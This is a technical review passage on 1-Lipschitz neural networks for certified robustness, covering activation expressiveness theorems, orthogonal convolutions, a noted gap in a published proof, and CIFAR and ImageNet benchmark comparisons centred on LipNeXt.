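The standard example is the absolute value |x|, which has slope −1 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. An ordinary network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, and the last layer adds the two values, which can also increase length by a factor of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 makes each one 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

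*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that a network cannot compute |x| exactly if it has one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and elementwise, non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz activations. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function, which rules out |x| because its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 and it is not linear.

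The proof tracks the gradient's length backwards from the output. No layer can increase this length, so it stays at 1 only if every layer preserves it. ReLU has slope 0 for negative values, so it shortens the gradient whenever a unit that contributes to the output is negative. The contributing units must therefore be positive for almost every input. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the linear layers on either side of it merge into one. Repeating the argument for each layer reduces the whole network to a single linear function, so it cannot represent |x|.

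The theorem does not rule out an accurate ReLU classifier, because a classifier's scores do not need slope 1 everywhere. It does imply a conflict between steep slopes and nonlinearity, and Anil and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained networks on handwritten digits with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The ReLU networks reached a slope of only about 8 at the training images, while networks with a sorting activation came much closer to 10. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were positive on every training image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

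### Sorting instead of zeroing

GroupSort divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MinMax, or MaxMin in some papers. ReLU turns the pair (3, −4) into (3, 0), which reduces its length from 5 to 3. MinMax turns it into (−4, 3), which still has length 5. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it also preserves the length of the gradient. The theorem about ReLU does not apply to MinMax, because each MinMax output depends on two values.

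MinMax gives the absolute value in three steps:

1. A linear layer maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has length |x|.
2. Sorting puts −|x|/√2 first and |x|/√2 second.
3. A second linear layer subtracts the first value from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both linear layers have spectral norm 1. MinMax folds the plane along its diagonal, which is equivalent to rotating the plane, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. A deep MinMax network folds its input space many times along directions learned in training.

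Anil and colleagues also compared activations by how well networks using them fit high-dimensional cones. A cone's value at each point is the distance to its tip, so its slope is 1 everywhere except at the tip. In their test, a network that fits the cone perfectly scores 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
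| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting all values together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MinMax also outperformed ReLU on image data. In estimates of the Wasserstein distance between real and generated CIFAR-10 images, where higher is better, ReLU reached 1.12 with spectral normalization and 1.39 with orthogonal weights, while MinMax reached 1.62 and 2.08, respectively. In this test, switching from ReLU to MinMax helped more than switching from spectral normalization to orthogonal weights.

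### What the approximation theorem covers

Anil and colleagues proved that MinMax networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. They first showed that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can do this if it meets two conditions. The family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. For any two inputs and any pair of output values the Lipschitz condition allows, it must also contain a function with those values at those inputs. MinMax networks meet the first condition because two networks can be placed side by side, given the same input, and have their outputs sorted to get the larger and the smaller.

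This construction needs a different constraint from the one most image classifiers in this field use, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix to 1. Giving the input to both networks turns x into (x, x), which is √2 times as long, so the spectral-norm limit rules it out. The theorem instead limits each row of the weight matrices, which allows values to be copied. For Euclidean distance between inputs, each row of the first matrix may have length at most 1, and in later matrices the absolute values in each row may add up to at most 1. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open, although in their experiments they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that networks with that constraint failed to approximate.

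The theorem also covers only a single output, while a classifier has one score per class. The certified radius M/√2 requires the whole vector of scores to be 1-Lipschitz. If the scores are only individually 1-Lipschitz, an input change of length r can shrink the difference between two scores by 2r, and the certified radius falls to M/2. In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still describe the general case of several outputs as unknown.

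### A function that MinMax networks cannot represent

Prach and Lampert found a simple function that MinMax networks with spectral-norm constraints cannot represent exactly. Its graph looks like the letter N:

- N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −½
- N(x) = −x for −½ ≤ x ≤ ½
- N(x) = x − 1 for x ≥ ½

For large x, the function rises by 2x − 2 between −x and x, so its average slope is 1 − 1/x. This approaches 1 as x grows, even though the function falls in the middle. Prach and Lampert prove that 1-Lipschitz networks with absolute value activations cannot have this property. The result extends to every activation with two linear pieces, including ReLU, and to MinMax, which can be built from the absolute value and the identity.

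The proof uses inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values are bounded, and a close approximation over a bounded range would be enough. Prach and Lampert tested the bounded case by training networks with three layers of width 40 on 1,000 points between −3 and 3, and concluded that a good approximation with MinMax seems impossible there too. An experiment with such small networks cannot settle the question that Anil and colleagues left open.

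The choice of norm matters here as well. The function can be written as

N(x) = max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1),

so a network that can make three copies of x needs only two sorts to compute it. The row limits in the approximation theorem permit the copies. Under the spectral norm, copying stretches the input by √3, and scaling it back flattens the function.

The N-activation of Prach and Lampert is N-shaped, and training sets the positions of its two bends. A network of width 2 with this activation can represent any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces, using k + 5 linear layers for a function with k bends. The theorem does not extend to functions of many inputs, such as the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image. Learned activations with three straight pieces can represent the same one-variable functions, but Prach and Lampert report that training them required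 three different learning rates and additional loss terms.

Householder activations generalize MinMax in another way. MinMax reflects a pair of values across the diagonal if they are in the wrong order, while a Householder activation learns the line of reflection. Prach and Lampert cite a proof that Householder networks can represent the same functions as MinMax networks, so any gain in accuracy must come from easier training or a more compact network.

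### How much accuracy a better activation brings

More expressive activations have brought only small gains on image classification. Prach and Lampert call the N-activation a "competitive replacement" for MinMax in certified classification, and they note that greater expressiveness does not necessarily raise certified accuracy.

LipNeXt uses an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. At β = 0.5 it equals MinMax up to a rotation, which the neighbouring orthogonal layers can absorb. Hu and colleagues compared four activations in the same network on CIFAR-10 (all figures in %):

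| Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 84.4 | 72.7 | 58.0 | 42.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 84.6 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| β = 0.75 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| β = 1 | 84.3 | 72.5 | 58.1 | 42.3 |

The best setting, β = 0.75, beats MinMax by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the differences on CIFAR-100 are just as small. MinMax and β = 0.5 have the same expressive power but differ by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, so part of the remaining difference could be chance.

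### ReLU works in residual layers

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that the trouble with ReLU depends on the architecture around it. They studied residual layers of the CPL type,

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

with τ small enough to keep the layer 1-Lipschitz. A single layer of this kind can sort a pair of values. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, b = 0 and τ = 2, it maps (x, y) to

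(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x)),

which is the larger value followed by the smaller one. The theorem about plain ReLU networks does not apply, because the input also reaches the output along a path that bypasses ReLU.

Murari and colleagues used this to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set, given enough width and depth. If the function has finitely many linear pieces, as the N-function does, these networks can represent it exactly.

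However, the proof does not separately limit the norm of the first linear map, which takes the image as input. It only requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. Practical versions hold the norm of this map at 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not cover these versions. Brau and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that the residual path makes CPL and SLL networks expressive enough, which is more than the theorem proves.

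A second theorem removes this difficulty with a new architecture that places additional linear maps between the residual layers. Every part has an explicit constraint. The width needs to be only three more than the number of inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR image, but the depth has no limit. The network as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, although some of the additional maps are not, because they may copy values. Murari and colleagues extend only the first theorem to several outputs, and the approximating networks are no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz in that case.

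### Corners need more linear pieces

Networks that use ReLU, MinMax, β-Abs or the N-activation are piecewise linear, meaning they are linear on each of many regions. Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this limits which points they can certify as robust. The points whose certified radius is exactly ε all have the same margin, so in a piecewise-linear network they form straight or flat segments. The points at true distance ε from the decision boundary can form a curve, because the set bends around any corner of the boundary. When they do, the two sets cannot coincide, and the network fails to certify some points that are robust.

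A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose class A contains the points (x, y) at which neither coordinate is positive, and class B contains all the others. The 1-Lipschitz score max(x, y) is positive exactly on class B, so it classifies every point correctly. At (1, 1) it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest point of class A is the corner (0, 0), at a distance of √2, or 1.41. Adding a third piece to get

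max(x, y, (x + y)/√2)

leaves the decision boundary in place and makes the certificate exact at (1, 1). In the directions halfway between the pieces, it still certifies only 92% of the true distance. With d coordinates and the same kind of corner, the largest coordinate alone certifies as little as 1/√d of the distance.

A network may therefore need many more linear pieces for good certificates than for correct classification. The number depends on the shape of the classes, and the argument does not show that image classes have such corners. The cone test isolates this problem, because a cone function gives the distance to a single point. MinMax networks fell short of a perfect score, but networks that sorted all their values together reached it with three layers, so piecewise-linear networks can come very close. The limit does not strictly apply to LipNeXt, because its last pooling layer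 computes the Euclidean length of each channel across the image, which is a curved function.

### Which filters preserve length

Ordinary image networks learn filters that blur an image or detect its edges. A theorem by Hu and colleagues appears to rule out both kinds of filter in a length-preserving network. According to the theorem, a single-channel convolution that evaluates its filter at every pixel and wraps around at the image borders preserves all distances only if the filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

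With a single channel, the matrix that a convolution applies at each frequency is just one number, which must have absolute value 1 to preserve length. A blur weakens fine detail and an edge detector weakens uniform areas, so neither preserves length.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of learned filters. Each block multiplies the channel values at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, moves some of the resulting channels by one pixel, and multiplies by Rᵀ to undo the first step. By default, one sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the other three quarters stay in place. A second orthogonal matrix and β-Abs follow. Hu and colleagues varied the share of shifted channels (all figures in %, certified at 36/255):

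| Channels shifted | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 53.6 | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| One quarter | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| All | 79.0 | 67.4 | 52.5 | 39.1 |

Without shifts, the blocks cannot combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel loses information about where things are in the image. Their comparison of two ways to handle the image edges fits this explanation. Padding with zeros marks the border but does not preserve length exactly, and it gave slightly better results than wrapping when the network had no other information about position. When each block added a learned map of positions to its input, wrapping did better, with a certified accuracy of 73.2% against 72.6%.

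These tests do not compare shifts with learned orthogonal filters in the same network. The closest comparison is with BRONet, which uses BRO convolutions. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a clean accuracy of 81.5% and a certified accuracy of 71.2% at 36/255. BRONet has 68 million parameters and reaches 81.6% and 70.6%, respectively. The two networks differ in more than their filters, but there is no sign that shifts lower accuracy.

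### A gap in the proof

The published proof of the theorem is incomplete. Hu and colleagues derive that the squared entries of a length-preserving filter add up to 1 and that the entries themselves add up to 1 or −1. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows only that the filter has at least one nonzero entry. They conclude that it has exactly one by treating the inequality as an equality, without justifying that step.

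The filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both conditions, since its squared entries add up to 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1 and its entries add up to 1. On a circular signal of three pixels, its shifted copies are perpendicular to one another, because −2/9 + 4/9 − 2/9 = 0. The convolution is therefore orthogonal and preserves length, even though the filter has three nonzero entries. So the theorem does not hold when the image is as small as the filter.

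On larger images, a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry. To preserve length, the filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a filter along a row of pixels has two or more nonzero entries, we can shift a copy until its first nonzero entry lines up with the original's last. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the dot product of the two copies is the product of these two entries. That product is not zero, so the copies are not perpendicular. The argument fails on the three-pixel circle because the shifted copy wraps around and overlaps the original elsewhere. For a k × k filter, this cannot happen if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which is five pixels for a 3 × 3 filter.

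### Several channels remove the restriction

The theorem does not carry over to convolutions that mix channels, because many different matrices preserve length at each frequency. The two-pixel pieces of BCOP are an example. With two channels u and v, one such piece computes

u′ᵢ = ½(uᵢ + vᵢ) + ½(uᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₋₁)

v′ᵢ = ½(uᵢ + vᵢ) − ½(uᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₋₁)

at pixel i. If v is zero everywhere, u′ is the average of two neighbouring pixels, which is a blur, and v′ is half their difference, which detects edges. Neither output preserves the length of the image by itself, but together they do, because each keeps what the other discards.

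LipNeXt's block can perform the same calculation. Its matrix R can turn the two channels into their scaled sum and difference, the shift moves the difference by one pixel, and Rᵀ turns the result back into two channels. If the shift wraps around at the image border, these three steps are a learned orthogonal convolution, although Hu and colleagues describe the design as free of convolutions. The network can therefore blur and detect edges.

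The restriction also doesn't apply to layers that may shrink their input. A filter with entries (½, ½) is 1-Lipschitz and blurs the image without a second channel, but it completely removes a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, along with any difference between classes that depended on that pattern. According to Hu and colleagues, experiments show that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, so these networks seem to shrink their inputs very little, unlike the ones that Li and colleagues trained with spectral normalization.

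### What training finds

An approximation theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that a network of practical size has them or that training will find them. Anil and colleagues showed that MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, has the same expressive power as sorting all values together. Several MinMax layers can carry out a full sort by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and a full sort can act like MinMax if widely spaced constants are added to the pairs, so that it only reorders values within each pair. Yet with 512 inputs and three layers, MinMax scored 0.72 on the cone test and the full sort scored 1.00. Anil and colleagues nevertheless report that the full sort is often harder to train.

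With β = 1, the β-Abs activation applies an absolute value to every channel, and Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of this setting to having no unchanged channels. But on bounded inputs, a layer can leave a channel unchanged by adding a large constant before the absolute value and subtracting it afterwards. The network with β = 1 can therefore represent everything that networks with other values of β can, so a limit on what it can represent does not explain why its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.7 points below that of the best setting.

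## How large is the accuracy gap on CIFAR and ImageNet?

LipNeXt has the highest clean accuracy of any 1-Lipschitz network in the published benchmarks. Trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data, it classifies 85.0% of the test images correctly and certifies 73.2% at a radius of 36/255. An unconstrained network from the same line of research gets about 94% right. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly and certifies 41.2% at the same radius, while a standard unconstrained network from 2015 gets about 76% right. The clean gap is about nine points on CIFAR-10 and about nineteen on ImageNet. The gap ranges from one point to more than thirty under other choices of training data, radius and comparison network.

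### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. The table combines figures from three papers. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRONet, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) enlarges LiResNet, and the third is the LipNeXt paper. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure first and the CIFAR-100 figure second, both in %. Generated images are training pictures made by a diffusion model, a program that learns to produce new images resembling a given set.

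| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 2021 | 21 | no | 74.6 / 43.3 | 61.4 / 29.2 | 46.4 / 18.8 | 32.1 / 11.0 |
| SOC-20 | 2021 | 27 | no | 76.3 / 47.8 | 62.6 / 34.8 | 48.7 / 23.7 | 36.0 / 15.8 |
| LOT-20 | 2022 | 18 | no | 77.1 / 48.8 | 64.3 / 35.2 | 49.5 / 24.3 | 36.3 / 16.2 |
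| CPL XL | 2022 | 236 | no | 78.5 / 47.8 | 64.4 / 33.4 | 48.0 / 20.9 | 33.0 / 12.6 |
| AOL Large | 2022 | 136 | no | 71.6 / 43.7 | 64.0 / 33.7 | 56.4 / 26.3 | 49.0 / 20.7 |
| SLL X-Large | 2023 | 236 | no | 73.3 / 47.8 | 64.8 / 36.7 | 55.7 / 28.3 | 47.1 / 22.2 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | no | 81.0 / 53.0 | 69.8 / 40.2 | 56.3 / 28.3 | 42.9 / 19.2 |
| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68 | no | 81.6 / 54.3 | 70.6 / 40.2 | 57.2 / 29.1 | 42.5 / 20.3 |
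| LipNeXt | 2026 | 64 | no | 81.5 / 53.3 | 71.2 / 41.3 | 59.2 / 30.5 | 45.9 / 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | no | 85.0 / 57.4 | 73.2 / 44.1 | 58.8 / 31.9 | 43.3 / 22.2 |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 83 | yes | 87.0 / 62.1 | 78.1 / 50.1 | 66.6 / 38.5 | 53.5 / 29.0 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | yes | 87.2 / 61.6 | 78.3 / 49.1 | 67.4 / 37.7 | 54.5 / 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 | yes | 88.2 / 62.1 | 79.2 / 51.2 | 68.0 / 38.5 | 54.9 / 27.5 |
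| LipNeXt | 2026 | 512 | yes | 92.7 / 63.6 | 81.7 / 55.2 | 68.6 / 39.2 | 55.8 / 28.3 |

Without generated images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 10.4 points between 2021 and 2026, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 11.8. The gains on CIFAR-100 were larger, at 14.1 and 14.9 points. But at the largest radius, neither BRONet nor LipNeXt has matched AOL's 2022 result on CIFAR-10 without generated images. AOL's training loss favours large margins, which lowers clean accuracy.

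Different papers' figures for one network, SLL X-Large, differ by more than some of the rows differ from each other. Hu, Leino and colleagues list its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 as 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3%. The later papers give 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%, with the same clean accuracy. At 108/255 the two figures differ by 4.2 points, and the higher one puts SLL ahead of AOL.

Two groups have also published results for LiResNet with generated images. On CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues report the same clean accuracy and the same certified accuracy at 36/255 as its developers, and come within half a point at the other radii. On CIFAR-100, their figures are all lower, by 1.1 points for clean accuracy and 2.5 points for certified accuracy at 108/255. A lead of one or two points on CIFAR-100 can therefore depend on who trained the network.

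### The table does not rank the layers

The networks in the table differ in depth, width, loss and training schedule as well as layer type, so the choice of layer may not explain all of BRO's large lead over Cayley. Lai and colleagues compared layers more fairly by keeping the LiResNet architecture, the loss and the generated images the same and replacing only the convolutional layers. Across seven kinds of layer, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 85.4% to 87.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 76.4% to 78.3%.

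In this test the Cayley layer from 2021 reached 86.7% and 77.7%, only 0.5 and 0.6 points behind BRO. The original Cayley network had reached 74.6% and 61.4%, so almost all of the improvement must come from the rest of the design and the additional images. The spread between layers was small even though memory limits forced Lai and colleagues to use six Cayley layers and two LOT layers where BRO had twelve.

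The change from the first LiResNet to the second supports the same conclusion. The 2023 version, which already used generated images, had a clean accuracy of 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 70.0% at a radius of 36/255. In 2024, Hu, Leino and colleagues kept its convolutional part, added large orthogonal dense layers at the end, and switched to a better image generator. Certified accuracy rose by 8.1 points.

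### ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet

Fewer groups have published results on ImageNet, and the radii differ from paper to paper. A dash in the table means that the papers report no accuracy at that radius. All accuracies are in %.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 2023 | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – | – |
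| LiResNet, model for radius 1 | 2023 | 51 million | no | 18.8 | – | – | – | 14.2 |
| LiResNet, enlarged | 2024 | 98 million | no | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 | – |
| LiResNet, enlarged | 2024 | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – | – |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 | – |
| BRONet | 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 | – |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
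| LipNeXt | 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, model for radius 1 | 2026 | 1 billion | no | 40.2 | – | – | – | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, model for radius 1 | 2026 | 2 billion | no | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

From the first LiResNet to the largest LipNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 11.4 points but certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by only 6.2, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy grew from 10.6 to 15.8 points. On CIFAR-10, this gap has stayed between about 10 and 14 points since 2021 for networks trained without generated images, except for AOL and SLL, which trade clean accuracy for larger margins.

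Lai and colleagues changed one component at a time to break down BRONet's lead over the enlarged LiResNet, which is 2.3 points in certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated images. A new loss added 1.3 points, then a length-preserving pooling layer added 0.5, and finally the BRO layers added 0.5. Making the changes in a different order might give different shares, but the result agrees with their layer comparison on CIFAR.

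Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet that researchers use as an intermediate test. Among models trained without generated images, clean accuracy rose from 32.1% for SLL in 2023 to 41.2% for BRONet and 45.5% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Certified accuracy at 36/255 for the same models rose from 23.2% to 29.0% and 35.0%. The enlarged LiResNet, trained with generated images, is ahead of all three, with 48.4% clean and 37.0% certified accuracy.

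### The same radius on different images

A radius of 36/255 is a weaker requirement on ImageNet than on CIFAR if the change covers the whole picture. A typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. A change of this length, spread evenly, alters each value by less than a tenth of a level, compared with about two thirds of a level on CIFAR. A radius of 1 on ImageNet allows about the same change per value as 36/255 does on CIFAR.

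By this measure, LipNeXt's 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is most comparable to its 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1. Its 41.2% on ImageNet at 36/255 covers much fainter changes. Other measures are also reasonable, because at the same radius an attacker who puts the whole change into a single colour value can alter it by the same amount in either image.

The results at the two ImageNet radii also come from different networks. Hu and colleagues trained one LipNeXt for each radius, setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. They chose 36/255 because papers on Lipschitz methods use it, and 1 because papers on randomized smoothing do. The LipNeXt trained for 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%. The one trained for radius 1 has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius and a clean accuracy of 41.0%, so training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.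 For the older LiResNet, the drop in clean accuracy is 26.8 points.

BRONet's ImageNet results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, by contrast, all come from one network. Its certified accuracy falls quickly at the larger radii, which it was not trained for. The version trained with generated images certifies 40.7% of the test images at 36/255 but only 21.6% at 108/255.

### The distance to an unconstrained network

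The main tables in the BRONet and LipNeXt papers compare only certified networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues report the accuracy of an ordinary network, ResNeXt-101, which they used for a different purpose. This large image network had already trained on 940 million loosely labelled photographs, and they fitted only its last layer to each dataset. The table compares its accuracy, which they give in whole percent, with the highest clean accuracies of the 1-Lipschitz networks.

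| Test set | Unconstrained | 1-Lipschitz, no generated images | Gap | 1-Lipschitz, generated images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94 | 85.0 | 9.0 | 92.7 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86 | 57.4 | 28.6 | 63.6 | 22.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 82 | 45.5 | 36.5 | 48.4 | 33.6 |

The ResNeXt is not a matched baseline, because it was pretrained on 940 million photographs containing information that CIFAR lacks. This pretraining probably helps most on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training pictures per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The gap of 28.6 points therefore reflects both the constraint and the pretraining, and it likely overstates how much the constraint reduces accuracy. However, only the last layer of the ResNeXt was fitted to CIFAR, and retraining the whole network might have raised its accuracy and widened the gap.

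Another reason the 1.3-point gap on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret is that LipNeXt's training data included the generated images and the ResNeXt's did not. An unconstrained network might also gain from these images.

The generated images also depend partly on the 940 million photographs. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained each diffusion model only on the dataset in question, but they then used the ResNeXt to score each generated image by its confidence in the intended class, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. LipNeXt was trained on the images they released, so its 92.7% result depends partly on a classifier trained on far more than CIFAR-10.

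A clean measurement would require training one architecture twice on the same images, with and without the constraint, and tuning each version separately, since the best learning rate and loss for a 1-Lipschitz network may not suit an ordinary one. The difference in accuracy would then measure the constraint's effect at that network size and with that data. Even if that difference were small, the gap to the best unconstrained networks could still be large, because they can use components such as attention that have no Lipschitz bound in their standard form.

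ResNet-50, an unconstrained network from 2015 with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, about 19 points lower, despite having some 80 times as many parameters. The LipNeXt for radius 1 is 35 points below ResNet-50. Newer unconstrained networks have surpassed ResNet-50, so the gap to the best of them is larger.

### The cost of robustness and the cost of proof

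A 1-Lipschitz network might lose clean accuracy for two reasons. Robustness to small changes may reduce accuracy on unmodified images, and requiring that robustness to be provable may reduce it further. Comparison with an adversarially trained network can separate the two effects, because adversarial training aims for robustness without providing a proof. Suppose an unconstrained network classifies 94% of the images correctly, an adversarially trained one 90%, and a 1-Lipschitz one 81%. Robustness would then account for four points of the thirteen-point gap, and the requirement of a proof would account for the other nine.

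These numbers are only an illustration. A real comparison needs an adversarially trained network of similar size, trained on the same images and against Euclidean perturbations of a similar radius. The benchmark tables for BRONet and LipNeXt contain no such network. Brau and colleagues quote 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images, but they state neither the distance measure nor the radius, so comparing this figure with LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255 does not show that the certified network is more robust. Without the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy, we also cannot use the figure to divide the clean accuracy gap into parts.

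The loss may not be peculiar to 1-Lipschitz designs, since other certified networks also lose accuracy. Lai and colleagues list several trained for a different distance measure, which limits the change to each pixel value. For changes of up to 2/255 per value, the most accurate has a clean accuracy of 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 62.7%. For changes of up to 8/255, the highest clean accuracy is 52.0%, with 35.3% certified. BRONet-L has a higher clean accuracy than both, at 81.6%.

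These radii limit the change to each value, while those in the benchmark table limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of 111/255, slightly beyond the largest standard radius, and changing them all by 8/255 gives 443/255. A network with only a Euclidean certificate therefore needs a radius of 111/255 to certify robustness against every change of up to 2/255 per value. BRONet-L certifies at most 42.5% of images at that radius. Its accuracy was 68.8% under attacks with the same per-value limit and 21.0% under attacks of up to 8/255 per value.

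### Where a 1-Lipschitz network loses its images

The shortfall in certified accuracy is easier to divide than the clean gap, because Lai and colleagues also attacked one of their own networks with Euclidean changes. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on BRONet-M, a smaller version of BRONet with 37 million parameters. Each CIFAR-10 test image then falls into one of four groups (figures in %):

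| Radius | Wrong before any change | Attack succeeds | Attack fails, no certificate | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 69.9 |
| 72/255 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 55.3 |
| 108/255 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 40.4 |

At 36/255, BRONet-M loses more accuracy to ordinary misclassification than to attacks and missing certificates combined. At 108/255, misclassification is no longer the largest loss. Without retraining this network, a tighter certificate could recover at most 6.2 points at the smallest radius and 22.2 at the largest (fourth column). The actual amount may be smaller, since a stronger attack might change some of the predictions counted in that column.

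Errors on clean images dominate more clearly on harder datasets. BRONet-M misclassifies 45.7% of clean CIFAR-100 images. At a radius of 36/255, attacks overturn another 7.0%, 7.3% withstand the attacks but have no certificate, and 40.0% are certified. On Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 59.0%, 4.7%, 7.1% and 29.2%. Raising certified accuracy at small radii on these datasets therefore mostly requires raising clean accuracy. Some of the errors would occur without the constraint too, since the ResNeXt trained on 940 million photographs misclassifies 14% of CIFAR-100 images.

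### LipNeXt's claims

Hu and colleagues presented LipNeXt at ICLR 2026. In the abstract, they claim the best clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and improvements in certified accuracy of up to 8 points on ImageNet at a radius of 1. LipNeXt is the newest image classifier in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial, although they decline to rank the designs by performance. The LipNeXt paper points to its code, and all the LipNeXt figures in the tables above are its developers' own measurements.

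Without generated images, the claim holds for clean accuracy and for certified accuracy at 36/255 and 72/255 on both CIFAR datasets. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only exception, but SLL is also ahead in their table, with 47.1% against 45.9% for the smaller LipNeXt and 43.3% for the larger. At 108/255 on CIFAR-100, SLL ties with the larger LipNeXt at 22.2%, and SLL leads with 23.3% if the older figures from Hu, Leino and colleagues are used.

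Part of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. Hu and colleagues say that their smallest version also beats earlier networks with similar parameter counts by clear margins. Against BRONet-L, this holds only for certified accuracy, which is 0.6, 2.0 and 3.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 as the radius grows. Its clean accuracy is 0.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 points lower on CIFAR-100.

When trained with generated images, LipNeXt leads at every radius on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 at radius 108/255, the largest LipNeXt reaches 28.3%, while the enlarged LiResNet reaches 29.0%, as reported by its developers. The LipNeXt paper omits this LiResNet result from its comparison and uses figures from Lai and colleagues, whose own LiResNet reached 26.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipNeXt trails the enlarged LiResNet at every radius, but Hu and colleagues report no Tiny-ImageNet result with generated images, so the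 two networks were not trained on the same data.

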